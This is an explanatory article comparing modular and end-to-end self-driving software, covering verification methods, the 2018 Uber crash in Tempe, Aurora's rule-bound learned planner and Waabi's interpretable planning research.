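# Verifiable and interpretable AI for self-driving vehicles: modular design, simulation training and end-to-end learning

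## What modular, end-to-end, interpretable and verifiable mean in driving software

A self-driving vehicle has sensors, usually cameras and often radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and a computer that turns their readings into steering, braking and acceleration. Engineers build the software in two broad ways. A modular pipeline splits the work into separate stages, usually perception, prediction, planning and control, and defines the data that passes between them. End-to-end learning trains the whole path from sensor data to driving plan together, using errors in the plan to adjust every part.

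*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) reports that the modular pipeline dominated for more than two decades and dates a decisive turn toward end-to-end networks to 2024 and 2025. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, finds that the software in use is still mostly modular. Developers disagree about which design is safer, and much of the disagreement is about how to check the software. Some hold that people must be able to inspect it and compare it with a stated requirement, while others think a long enough record of good driving, on the road or in a simulator, is sufficient.

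### A pedestrian in a modular pipeline

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph and a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. The cameras produce grids of pixels, and the lidar produces a cloud of points, each with a distance. The perception stage reduces this data to a list of objects, which might describe her as a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and two metres right of the lane, moving left at 1.4 metres per second. The prediction stage gives each object one or more likely paths over the next several seconds, perhaps with an 80% chance that she crosses and a 20% chance that she stops at the edge. The planning stage uses those paths, the map and the route to choose a trajectory for the car, such as a smooth stop five metres short of her. The control stage converts the trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle.

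In a modular system, an engineer can read what each stage passes to the next. If the car fails to brake for someone, the engineer can use the log to check whether perception failed to detect them, prediction got their direction wrong, or the planner chose a bad path despite a correct forecast. Teams can also replace one stage without rebuilding the rest.

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) points out that the detector in a modular system typically outputs a box and a class label and drops the surrounding context. The planner then cannot use the fact that a pedestrian in the road is looking at her phone. Mistakes also carry forward, since each stage takes the previous one's output as given. Each stage also has its own training target, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes that detection scores may have little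 to do with good planning. For example, a detector graded on average accuracy can lose as many points for an error on a parked van behind a fence as for an error on the pedestrian.

### The same scene in one network

In the purest end-to-end design, a neural network turns pixels directly into steering and braking commands. An early example is ALVINN, a road-following system from 1989 that Kapse describes. It fed a 30-by-32 grid of camera values and an 8-by-32 grid of laser distances through 29 hidden units to produce a steering direction. Today's networks are much larger, and any information they hold about a pedestrian is spread over many internal numbers, none of them labelled "pedestrian". An engineer can record all of these numbers and still be unable to tell whether the car slowed for the pedestrian or for a shadow beside her.

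Engineers call such a system a black box because they can observe its outputs but not the reasons for them. It lacks intermediate outputs, which are human-readable results computed on the way to a plan, such as a detected pedestrian or a map of occupied space. According to *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), this lack makes it hard to find where an error began.

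End-to-end driving is appealing because of how the network is trained. In imitation learning, engineers give the network recordings of human driving, and training adjusts every layer, from the plan back to the pixels, until the output comes close to what the human did. The network can therefore keep anything about the woman that helps predict a good driver's braking, including her phone, without engineers having to specify it.

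The weakness is that the recordings come mostly from people who braked in time. Guan and colleagues describe how a small deviation takes the car into situations that are rare in the training data, where the software's next output is worse, and the errors compound.

Reinforcement learning addresses that problem by letting the system act, usually in a simulator, and scoring the results. The system gains reward for progress toward the destination and loses it for collisions, and training adjusts the system to increase the total. The method needs no human recordings and can include near misses that nobody would stage on a street. It also takes much more computation than imitation, and a badly written reward produces bad driving. Nebot and Berrio Perez say that developers commonly use imitation first to teach ordinary driving, then reinforcement learning for rare and dangerous cases. Both methods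 can be used in modular and end-to-end systems, and a modular system may well contain a planner that learned by imitation.

### Networks with readable intermediate outputs

Some networks fall between the extremes because engineers train them as a whole but they still produce outputs a person can read. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniAD, which is a good example because its parts closely match the stages of a pipeline.

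UniAD first converts images from several cameras into one grid of features seen from above. A tracking part finds the woman in that grid and follows her from frame to frame, while a mapping part marks lanes, dividers and crossings. A forecasting part then predicts several possible paths for every road user at once, including the car itself, since each one's movement affects the others. Another part predicts which cells of the grid she and everyone else will occupy at each coming moment. The planner proposes a path for the car, and a last step adjusts it by minimising a cost:

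cost(τ) = a·‖τ − τ̂‖² + b·Σₜ D(τₜ, Oₜ)

Here τ̂ is the path the network proposed, τ is the adjusted path, and Oₜ is the map of occupied cells at time t. The first term keeps the adjusted path near the proposal. D grows as the path gets closer to an occupied cell, so the second term pushes the path away from where the woman will be. The weights a and b balance the two terms.

An engineer can display the tracks, the map, the forecasts and the occupied cells. But the network part of the planner works from internal vectors and the feature grid, which may hold information the display leaves out. Only the final adjustment uses the occupancy map directly. "Interpretable" ought to mean having internal states or explanations that people can read *and that bear on what the system does*. A correct box around the woman on an engineer's screen is weak evidence that the car braked because of her.

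Guan and colleagues distinguish networks that learn to detect pedestrians only as a training exercise from those that keep producing the detections on the road. The first kind outputs only a trajectory once it is in the car. With the second kind, engineers can log the detections and other software can use them. Guan and colleagues warn that even then, a jointly trained system can be harder to debug than a modular one, because it may be unclear which part is responsible for a good or bad result. Joint training can also teach shortcuts, such as relying on the car's own speed and neglecting the cameras.

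They define "end-to-end" broadly enough to include systems like UniAD, so the label alone does not settle what anyone can read. Commercial systems spread out along the whole range:

- Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, binds a learned planner with written traffic rules.
- Waabi trains its driver as a whole and keeps readable intermediate outputs.
- Waymo and Mobileye check a learned driver with a safety layer, a separate component that examines the planned path and can reject or replace it.
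- NVIDIA's Alpamayo writes out reasons for its driving in words.
- Tesla and Wayve argue for end-to-end learning most strongly, although *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* counts both among the designs that retain some modularity.

### Three meanings of "verifiable"

A system is verifiable if someone can check it against a stated requirement. People in the field use the word for three different kinds of check, and switching between them causes much confusion.

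One way to verify driving software is by inspection. If the software must register every pedestrian within 50 metres, an engineer can check the log to see whether it did. This requires intermediate outputs that a person can read, and it covers only the cases someone has checked.

Another is proof. Here the requirement is usually an invariant, a rule that the software must keep at every moment, such as not leaving the roadway. Take the rule that the car must always be able to stop in the clear space ahead. At speed v, with reaction delay t and braking a, it needs a distance of

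d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 44 mph (19.7 metres per second), with half a second of delay and braking of 7 metres per second squared, d is about 37 metres. If a planner never picks a speed for which d exceeds the clear distance, a mathematician can prove the rule for every possible situation, including ones nobody has tested. The proof holds only if the brakes deliver the deceleration a and perception reports the clear distance correctly. Wang, Li and Zhao (2026), in *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety*, discuss such proofs, known as formal verification, in connection with modular systems. This makes sense because a proof needs a defined quantity, such as the distance to an object, and a network that goes straight from pixels to steering doesn't produce one along the way.

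The remaining kind is testing to a statistical standard, which doesn't require seeing inside the system. Suppose the requirement is fewer than one death per 100 million miles, slightly better than the rate on US roads. If the true rate is p deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is about e^(−pn). That chance falls below 5% when pn reaches 3, which means 300 million miles without a death. Strictly, a major software change restarts the count, and miles on sunny highways are weak evidence of safety on wet city streets. These demands help explain why developers want simulated miles to count.

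A system that passes one of these checks may still fail the others. A fully interpretable system can drive badly. A black box could have an excellent driving record over hundreds of millions of miles even though nobody can explain a single manoeuvre. A planner with a proven stopping rule can still hit a person if the perception system gets that person's location wrong.

Agarwal (2026), in *Compound AI*, makes a similar comparison for General Motors, where he directs onboard autonomy. He rates modular systems as strong on inspection and safety assurance but weak at handling new places, and pure end-to-end systems as the reverse. He thinks guardrails make an end-to-end network safer but leave it about as hard to inspect and validate. He is arguing for GM's own design, which adds readable perception outputs to an end-to-end network, so his ranking is hardly neutral. His point about guardrails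 still holds, because a check on the final path can show that the path was acceptable but not how the network arrived at it.

### Tests, operating domains and safety cases

The value of a test result depends heavily on whether the system's actions affect what happens next in the test. In open-loop testing, engineers play back a recorded drive, have the software produce a plan at each moment and score the plan against what the human driver did. If the software brakes slightly late for the woman, it loses a few points, and the next frame puts the car back where the human had it. In closed-loop testing, the system acts and the scene responds, so late braking leaves the car closer to her and makes the next decision harder.

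Open-loop tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but Guan and colleagues stress that they cannot measure how well a system recovers from its own mistakes. They can also give a safe plan a low score because it differs from the one the human driver chose. Closed-loop tests mostly take place in simulators, so their results are subject to the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and in the same situation on the road.

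Developers also restrict a system to an operating domain (formally, the operational design domain), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times in which it has approval to operate. A system works "zero-shot" when it performs well in a new setting, such as rain, without any training data from that setting.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its main claim might be that a vehicle can run without a driver on certain streets in daylight. Narrower claims, about pedestrians or brake failure for example, support the main one, and each is based on inspections, proofs, test results or a combination of these. A critic can then challenge a particular claim or the reasoning that links it to the evidence.

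### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major transport accidents in the US, used the vehicle's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

The vehicle was a modified Volvo SUV with modular software. Its operating domain covered pre-mapped routes at up to 45 mph, day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software enforced the route, while the operator in the driver's seat had to judge the weather. The road that night was dry and lit by street lamps.

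Radar picked the woman up 5.6 seconds before impact, which was early enough. What the perception and prediction stages then made of her is in the log:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
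| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. That alone need not have been fatal, since something was plainly moving across the road. The problem was how the prediction stage used the labels. It forecast an object's path from its tracking history (where it had been) and a goal that depended on its class. Vehicles and bicycles in a lane were generally given the goal of travelling along the lane, while unknown objects were given no goal and treated as stationary. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the tracking history and treated the woman as a new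 object. This happened several times in four seconds, and each time the software lost the earlier positions that showed her moving straight across the road.

The software also could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's observed movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

At 1.5 seconds the planner produced a path around the object's right side. By 1.2 seconds that path no longer worked, and the software registered an emergency, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. It relied on the operator to step in, but she got no alert when the delay began.

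Uber had also capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared, and its rate of build-up at 5 metres per second cubed. Reaching the full permitted braking would therefore have taken 1.4 seconds, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. Braking within the caps from that moment could still have reduced the car's speed by roughly 8 mph. But the design did not allow maximum braking just to soften a collision, so after the one-second delay the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, grabbed the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

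The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's system. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no rule for choosing between competing commands.

NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, not the software, and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak oversight of operators, the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk and inadequate state supervision as contributing factors. The software's part is still unusually clear for a failure of this kind because the design was modular. Investigators could see that the sensors had worked, that the system had kept changing its label for the woman, that the prediction module had discarded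 her tracking history, and that a deliberate rule had held back the brakes.

Inspecting the software before the crash would have revealed the missing goal and the discarded history if someone had looked for them. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed mid-block. A proof might not have helped, because the predictions were wrong. An invariant requiring the planned path to stay clear of every *predicted* path would have held until the last second or so.

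No one can say whether an end-to-end network would have braked. It would have had no class labels to switch between, so this particular fault could not have occurred. But its training recordings might have included very few people pushing bicycles across a dark road, and investigators would have had no table to read afterwards.

Because the stages were readable, Uber could make specific repairs. It changed the software to keep the tracking history when a classification changes, and added crossing mid-block as a possible goal for pedestrians. It also removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to soften an unavoidable crash, raised the cap on brake build-up to 20 metres per second cubed and left the Volvo's emergency braking switched on. At NTSB's request, Uber ran the crash data through the revised software. It reported that the new version classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres,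 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began to brake more than 4 seconds before it. That is ample distance to stop from 45 mph, but this was a single re-run by the developer, and the correct response was already known.

Aurora bought the Uber unit in 2021. Raquel Urtasun, who had been the unit's chief scientist, founded Waabi the same year.

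## Aurora's learned planner bound by written traffic rules

Aurora makes the Aurora Driver, a package of software, sensors and computers that drives heavy freight trucks on highways in the southern United States. Chris Urmson, who led the Google project that became Waymo, co-founded the company in 2017 and is its chief executive. In June 2024 he published a short post on the Driver's design, which Aurora calls "Verifiable AI".

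Urmson (2024), in *Aurora's Verifiable AI Approach to Self-Driving*, begins with the example of a lane change. Simple rules are enough for moving into an empty lane or staying put when a vehicle is alongside. They help little when the gap is tight, or when a driver in the next lane slows slightly, possibly to make room. Aurora's software learns to judge these harder cases from recordings of expert drivers. But traffic codes also contain rules that leave no room for judgement, such as stopping at a red light, and Aurora's engineers write these into the planner as invariants rather than relying on the software to learn them.

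"Verifiable" here mostly means that people can inspect the system and test it part by part. Aurora published four posts on the subject in 2024, and none contains a mathematical proof that a truck follows its rules.

### Proposing and ranking trajectories

Drew Bagnell, another of Aurora's founders, gives a fuller account of the planner. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, calls it a "proposer-ranker" design. It runs in a loop:

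1. The software proposes a broad set of trajectories, all of which the truck could physically drive.
2. A learned function scores each trajectory in the current scene, taking account of the surroundings, other road users' recent movements and the truck's own earlier decisions.
3. Written rules count against any trajectory that breaks an invariant.
4. The truck starts to follow the trajectory with the highest score.
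5. New sensor readings come in and the software begins again, many times per second.

Engineers apply physical limits at the proposal stage because these are easy to build into the way the software generates trajectories. They apply more complicated requirements, such as not avoiding one collision by causing another, at the ranking stage, because checking a finished candidate is much easier than making a generator respect a complicated constraint every time. Bagnell compares the difficulty to the trouble image generators have giving people the right number of fingers.

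Bagnell doesn't specify whether the planner rejects a trajectory that breaks a rule or only gives it a very bad score. The result is the same in ordinary driving, but the difference matters when every available trajectory breaks some rule.

### Learning the score from expert drivers

Inverse reinforcement learning turns reinforcement learning around: it starts with behaviour, here the recordings of expert drivers, and looks for a reward that would explain it. Aurora uses a version called maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in which the probability that an expert picks a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its reward:

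P(τ | c) = exp R(c, τ) / Σ exp R(c, τ′)

Here c is the scene, τ is one trajectory, R is the reward, and the sum runs over all the candidates τ′. Training adjusts R to make the experts' choices as probable as possible. For each recording, it raises the reward of the trajectory the expert chose in proportion to 1 − P, and lowers the reward of every other candidate in proportion to that candidate's own P. The adjustment is therefore larger when the model gave the expert's choice a lower probability. "Maximum entropy" means that the formula adds as few assumptions as possible to what the recordings show.

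Suppose a truck is approaching a stop sign at an empty junction, and the training data contains 100 recordings of similar approaches. Urmson mentions that people commonly roll through stop signs, so say that 57 of the 100 drivers did. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic follows the formula:

| Candidate trajectory | Recordings | Learned reward | Probability from learning alone | Probability once the rule removes the roll |
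|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll through at 5 mph | 57 | 2.0 | 57% | 0% |
| Stop at the line, then go | 35 | 1.5 | 35% | 82% |
| Stop and wait ten seconds | 8 | 0.0 | 8% | 18% |

With only the learned reward, the planner would roll through the stop sign, because most of the drivers did. With the rule, it stops and then goes. If the engineers used a penalty instead of an outright ban, the penalty would have to be more than 0.5 here, and larger at any junction where drivers roll through more often.

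Aurora can also correct the reward without a rule. In simulated scenes where expert recordings are missing or unhelpful, its annotators mark which of two trajectories is better. With two candidates, the formula gives the chance that an annotator prefers one of them. If annotators chose the full stop over the roll 95 times in 100, training would raise the reward for stopping to about 2.9 points above the reward for rolling. That would fix the fault at junctions similar to the labelled ones, whereas a written rule applies at every stop sign the software detects.

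### How an invariant holds from one moment to the next

Bagnell wants invariants mainly for rare events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down an interstate or a driver running a red light. Few experts have encountered these events, and those who have may have handled them badly. He thinks that learning what engineers could design in is slow, expensive and prone to error.

He uses "invariant" in the computer scientist's sense, which relies on induction. If the truck is on the roadway now, and every plan it follows keeps it there until the next decision, it never leaves. But this works only if the planner always has at least one acceptable plan to choose from. A truck travelling at 45 mph that can brake at 4 metres per second squared after a half-second delay needs about 61 metres to stop. If the light turns red when the truck is 40 metres away, no candidate plan stops it in time, and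 it will run the light even though it has broken no rule so far. The planner has to act earlier, for instance by slowing for amber. In general, engineers have to rule out both violations and the situations that make them unavoidable, which is much harder than copying a rule from the traffic code.

### Tracing a fault at a green light

The planner works from readable predictions about the scene, the other main part of Verifiable AI. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Transparency*, gives the example of a truck that fails to move off at a green light. Perception may have missed the signal or got its colour wrong, the software may have wrongly predicted that an approaching car would run its own red light, or the planner may have chosen badly despite good information. Engineers can check each possibility in the log. If the colour was wrong, they can collect more images of similar lights, retrain that part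 and test it on its own. Without such predictions, Bagnell argues, they can only find more data, retrain the whole network and hope that this fixes the problem.

He also expects this structure to cut testing enormously. If traffic lights appear in 200 combinations of colour, weather and sun angle, and the traffic around a junction takes 1,000 forms, testing one undivided network on every pairing requires 200,000 cases. Testing the light reader and the traffic predictor separately requires 1,200.

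Testing the parts separately saves work only if they fail independently, and sometimes they don't. A tall trailer can hide a signal, so traffic affects how well the software reads lights. Much of the trouble in the Tempe crash came from how the stages worked together, which separate tests could easily have missed.

Bagnell accepts that inspection has limits. A person may be able to say they thought the light was red but not why, and he does not expect engineers to see arbitrarily far into a statistical model either. He also does not say how many of Aurora's predictions are explicit labels and how many are internal vectors that carry the same information. An engineer can read a label directly but needs another tool to decode a vector. Aurora has built and tested fully end-to-end driving networks, and Bagnell says they showed how important transparency is. He gives no results from those trials,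 so outsiders cannot compare the approaches themselves.

On its July 2026 earnings call, Aurora (2026) described applying this kind of analysis to a crash in Fort Worth. A person was driving one of its trucks with the automated system disengaged. The truck entered a junction on a light that had been green for more than 25 seconds, and a vehicle running the red light hit it. From the logs and a simulation, Aurora concluded that its software had perceived the other vehicle nearly six seconds before the collision and would have slowed enough to avoid it. At 45 mph, a truck covers about 120 metres in six seconds, so the claim is plausible. But the logs are evidence only of what the software detected, and the conclusion that the truck would have avoided the crash rests on the developer's own simulation, much like Uber's re-run of the Tempe crash. In 2024, Bagnell reported a larger exercise of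 the same kind, in which Aurora simulated fatal tractor-trailer collisions between Dallas and Houston from 2018 to 2022 and concluded that its system would have prevented all of them.

### Urmson and Urtasun on end-to-end learning

Urmson expects developers of pure end-to-end systems to have to patch them endlessly. A network that learns from human driving also learns to roll through stop signs. Its developers add code that forces a stop, then find another bad habit and add more code. Urmson calls this "whack-a-mole" and compares it to chatbot developers blocking one bad source after another. He argues that without a systematic framework, the code becomes impossible to maintain, so any system its developers call end-to-end either isn't really end-to-end or will eventually stop being so.

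Five days after Urmson's post, Raquel Urtasun of Waabi announced that her company had raised $200 million. In her post, quoted in FreightWaves' *Dueling approaches to AI in autonomous trucking*, she said Waabi had a single end-to-end system that can "generalize to any situation that might happen on the road", including ones it has never encountered. Urmson had not named Waabi, but FreightWaves presented the two posts as a debate. Some large backers supported both companies. Uber had invested in each, and Volvo was building trucks with Aurora while its venture arm invested in Waabi.

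Part of the disagreement is about data. Bagnell concedes that a network with unlimited data and computing power would need no built-in structure, and Urmson that data-driven systems overtake hand-engineered ones as computing gets cheaper. Both concessions support Urtasun's side, because the more driving data a developer can gather or simulate, the less Aurora's readable predictions should add to performance, though they would still help engineers find faults. Aurora's case is strongest for rare events, where recordings are scarce and a simulator may get the details wrong.

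Urmson's prediction that pure systems won't remain so has held up fairly well. Waymo and Mobileye have safety layers, and even Tesla and Wayve retain some modularity. His claim about endless patching is weaker, because developers can also correct a network by removing the rolling stops from its training data or penalising them in simulation. Aurora itself uses preference labels to make this kind of correction.

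Written rules also need exceptions. A police officer may wave traffic through a red light, and cones may lead vehicles across a solid line. Engineers have to write in each exception or find a more general rule that covers it. Such cases are common in construction zones. According to Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026), validation for the "full spectrum" of complex construction on its highway routes was due with the next software release, a year after the trucks first ran without drivers.

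Urtasun's claim is much harder to test. No list of successes could show that a system handles *any* situation, and the funding announcement is more a statement of confidence than a report of evidence. Generalisation is also not unique to end-to-end systems. In its *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026), Aurora called its system "sufficiently generalized" to begin scaling across the Sun Belt. It then approved driverless runs on the Dallas–Laredo route, more than 400 miles long, within six weeks of its first supervised trips there. This is decent evidence that a planner with written rules can move to a new road quickly, although Texas highways are much alike.

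In 2024, Aurora's leaders based their case on the design of the software. In its 2026 letters to shareholders, the company instead emphasises how quickly the system takes on new routes and conditions, its reliability and the cost of hardware. This is the main change in how Aurora presents itself.

### Misread roads and conflicting rules

Bagnell points out that engineers can write "don't depart the roadway" only if the software has a meaningful representation of a roadway. The rule then applies to the roadway as the software perceives it. A typical American truck is about 2.6 metres wide and a highway lane about 3.7, leaving roughly 55 centimetres on each side. If the software places the edge of the road 80 centimetres too far to the right, the planner can satisfy the rule while the truck's right wheels run on the gravel.

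Engineers can allow for this by adding a margin. If the error never exceeds 20 centimetres, a planner that stays 20 centimetres inside the perceived edge will also stay on the real road. Only testing can support the assumption that perception stays within that limit. Suppose tests show that it does in 99.99% of readings. At ten readings per second, that still leaves a bad reading about every 17 minutes. A single bad reading does little harm because the next decision corrects it, but a long run of them with a common cause, such as worn lane markings, is dangerous.

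Aurora tries to reduce that danger by combining sources. Anderson (2024), in *The Future of AI in Self-Driving*, explains that the system relies less on a camera and more on lidar and radar when the camera's readings are poor, and gives sensor readings priority over the map when the two disagree. The map can supply a lane edge that no sensor can detect, but it does not help if roadworks have moved the lane since the last update.

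Rules can also conflict. For example, a car could be coming the wrong way in the truck's lane, with another vehicle alongside on the left and grass on the right. Braking in the lane leads to a head-on crash, moving left hits the neighbouring vehicle, and moving right takes the truck off the roadway. If the planner discards every trajectory that breaks a rule, it has none left. Penalising violations instead lets it drive onto the grass, which is surely right, but makes staying on the roadway a strong preference rather than an invariant.

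Ranking the rules is a sensible compromise. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying on the roadway, engineers could try to prove the weaker but still useful statement that the truck leaves the roadway only when every other candidate leads to a predicted collision. An investigator could check this against the log. Bagnell gives wrong-way traffic as a reason for having invariants but does not explain how Aurora orders them. Mobileye, by contrast, has published its safe-distance rule as explicit formulas.

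### Driverless miles and observers in the cab

Aurora began hauling freight without a driver at the end of April 2025. According to Aurora's *Second Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025), the trucks covered more than 20,000 driverless miles by the end of June, all by day and in clear weather, and started running at night in July. Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that the total passed 100,000 miles in October. It had reached 250,000 by January 2026, and in February Aurora (2026) announced that it had validated the system for rain, fog and heavy wind. On its July 2026 call, Aurora put the total at nearly 440,000 miles by the end of June, with no collisions attributed to the Aurora Driver.

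An observer was in the cab for most of that distance. A couple of weeks after the launch, the truck maker Paccar asked for observers to return to the cabs of its vehicles, as Transport Topics reported in *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). In May 2026 Aurora was still presenting a new fleet of International trucks as its way to run without a "partner-requested observer". Aurora counts the observed miles as driverless, but they are weaker evidence than miles with an empty cab because the observer might have noticed trouble.

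The new trucks began running in July 2026 with nobody behind the wheel. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that they started between Dallas and Houston, on a network that then had 10 driverless routes. Urmson put the fleet at 25 trucks in late July, only a handful of them the new model, Transport Topics reported, and Paccar had no plans yet to remove people from its own trucks. In October, *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (Fung, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, described Aurora's trucks on the highway between Dallas and Houston letting cars merge from a ramp and changing lanes to give room to a truck on the shoulder.

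Aurora itself decides which collisions count as attributed, and its record of no attributed collisions does not mean there were no collisions. Even if its attributions are correct, 440,000 miles without an attributed collision rules out, with 95% confidence, only a rate worse than about one every 147,000 miles. The record is far too short to judge the risk of deaths, which would take some 300 million miles. Aurora also began driving at night and in bad weather and introduced new hardware during those miles, so the current system has driven fewer than 440,000 miles.

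Aurora relies on a safety case as well as mileage, and it says a third party has validated that case. Its miles should accumulate much faster if it meets its target of more than 200 driverless trucks by the end of 2026. The trucks it runs for one customer, Werner, each average about 4,000 miles a week. At that pace, 200 trucks would need a little over seven years to cover 300 million miles.

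## Waabi Driver, a network trained as a whole with readable intermediate outputs

Waabi, Raquel Urtasun's company in Toronto, makes the Waabi Driver, a package of software, sensors and computers for trucks and, more recently, robotaxis. Urmson's case against pure end-to-end systems applies to it only in part, because Urtasun also rejects the black box. In the interview *Raquel Urtasun explains Waabi's 'AI-first' approach to autonomy* (James, 2021), she criticised both usual designs. The hand-engineered pipeline uses AI only for small subproblems inside an overly complicated system. Engineers tune it by hand, and its planner relies on cost functions they wrote, which make poor use of uncertainty. A black box needs less tuning, but nobody can explain or verify its decisions, and she said it cannot generalise to new situations.

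As Urtasun wrote in *The next frontier*, her June 2024 funding announcement, black-box developers also need enormous amounts of human driving data from large connected fleets, and even that much data contains too few dangerous situations.

### What Waabi means by "verifiable end-to-end"

In the interview with James, Urtasun said "end-to-end trainable" means that the whole system can learn from data without manual tuning. "Interpretable" means that it produces representations from which engineers can trace why it made a decision. She also said that the system reasons, meaning that it weighs options using probability and optimisation instead of producing an action in a single pass through a network.

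Waabi later added the word "verifiable", and in June 2026 it called the Driver the industry's only verifiable end-to-end AI system with human-like reasoning (Waabi, 2026). Urtasun's 2024 announcement comes closest to defining the term. She used "provably safe" for a system that developers have validated and verified before deployment, with scientific evidence forming the safety case. This involves inspection and testing, much of it in the company's simulator, Waabi World, but no mathematical proof about the truck's behaviour. Waabi's use of "verifiable" is close to Aurora's in this respect.

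The designs may also be closer than they appeared in the 2024 debate. Waabi's launch text for the Driver, reposted in Self Drive News' *Waabi Driver Unveiled*, described the software as "modular", with interpretable representations between the parts. Aurora had been a minor investor in Waabi's first funding round.

Waabi has released few details of the network. Fortune (2024) reported that it differs from the Transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT. The best guide to how such a system could work is a series of papers by Urtasun's groups at Uber, the University of Toronto and Waabi. These papers describe research models, and the product may differ from all of them.

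### From a learned cost map to predicted occupancy

The series begins with the Neural Motion Planner, which Urtasun's group presented in 2019. It takes in lidar readings and a high-definition map, which records the lanes and other fixed features of the road in detail. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2021) explains that the network detects other road users and forecasts their movements, and that people can read these detections and forecasts. The network also produces a cost volume, which assigns a number to each position around the car at each moment in the next few seconds, with lower numbers for better positions. The planner uses these numbers to score a set of candidate trajectories and picks the one with the lowest score.

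Training adjusts the whole network to reduce a joint loss, which in outline is

L = L_plan + β·L_perception

L_plan falls as the lowest-cost trajectory gets closer to the one a human drove. L_perception falls as the detections and forecasts become more accurate, and β sets the balance between the two losses. The network learns slowly from the planning loss alone, because a human trajectory passes through only a small part of the cost volume and carries little information about the rest. The perception loss gives the network many more examples to learn from in each scene.

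In this design, the detections and the cost volume come from the same network, but the planner uses only the cost volume, which could mark the spot where a detected car has stopped as a good place to drive. Five years later, Biswas, Casas and colleagues, including Urtasun, objected in *QuAD* (2024) that nothing guarantees that the detections and the plan agree, so the detections cannot explain the plan.

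The group had begun to close the gap with a planner called P3, described in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020). Its network predicted occupancy, the probability that road users will fill each part of the scene at each future moment, and used that prediction directly as a planning cost. The group still trained the whole network together. A successor, *MP3* (2021), dropped the high-definition map and used the network's own readable predictions as costs. In a closed-loop simulator, it was far more robust than the planners it was compared with, although it had no extra training for that test.

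Both predicted occupancy over a whole grid, which takes a lot of computation, most of it for places the vehicle could never reach. In 2023 the group introduced ImplicitO, a model that can give the occupancy of any single point on request. QuAD, from Waabi and Toronto, built a planner around ImplicitO.

### How QuAD chooses a trajectory

QuAD starts from the last five lidar sweeps and the map's lane centrelines. A network turns these into a top-down grid of features, which people cannot read. Another part of the network takes any position (x, y) and future time t and returns the probability that some road user will be there. These probabilities already include motion, so a car doing 65 mph shows up as a patch of high probability that moves 29 metres along the road each second.

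Meanwhile, a separate component generates five-second candidate trajectories that keep to the lane, change lane, edge away from an obstacle or brake hard. Each follows a simple model of how the vehicle can move. At every half-second step, QuAD looks up occupancy in and around the space the vehicle would fill. Many candidates pass through nearly the same places, so QuAD merges nearby lookup points, which cuts the number of lookups from millions to tens of thousands.

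The cost of a trajectory τ is a weighted sum,

J(τ) = Σᵢ wᵢ·fᵢ(τ)

where each fᵢ measures something a person can name, such as collision risk, small gaps to other vehicles, discomfort or lack of progress. For collision risk, QuAD takes the highest occupancy probability inside the vehicle's outline at each step and keeps a running total, so that an early collision costs more than a late one. With ten steps, a probability of 0.6 at two seconds stays in seven of the running totals and adds 4.2. The same probability at 4.5 seconds adds only 1.2.

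Suppose a truck is in the right-hand lane, a car is joining from a ramp ahead and a van is coming up on the left. The numbers here are invented, with a weight of 10 on collision risk, 2 on small gaps and 1 on each of the others:

| Candidate | Collision risk | Small gaps | Discomfort | Lost progress | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 43.6 |
| Ease off | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
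| Move left | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 9.2 |

The truck slows down. An engineer who wants to know why it stayed in its lane can see that most of the penalty for moving left came from the van.

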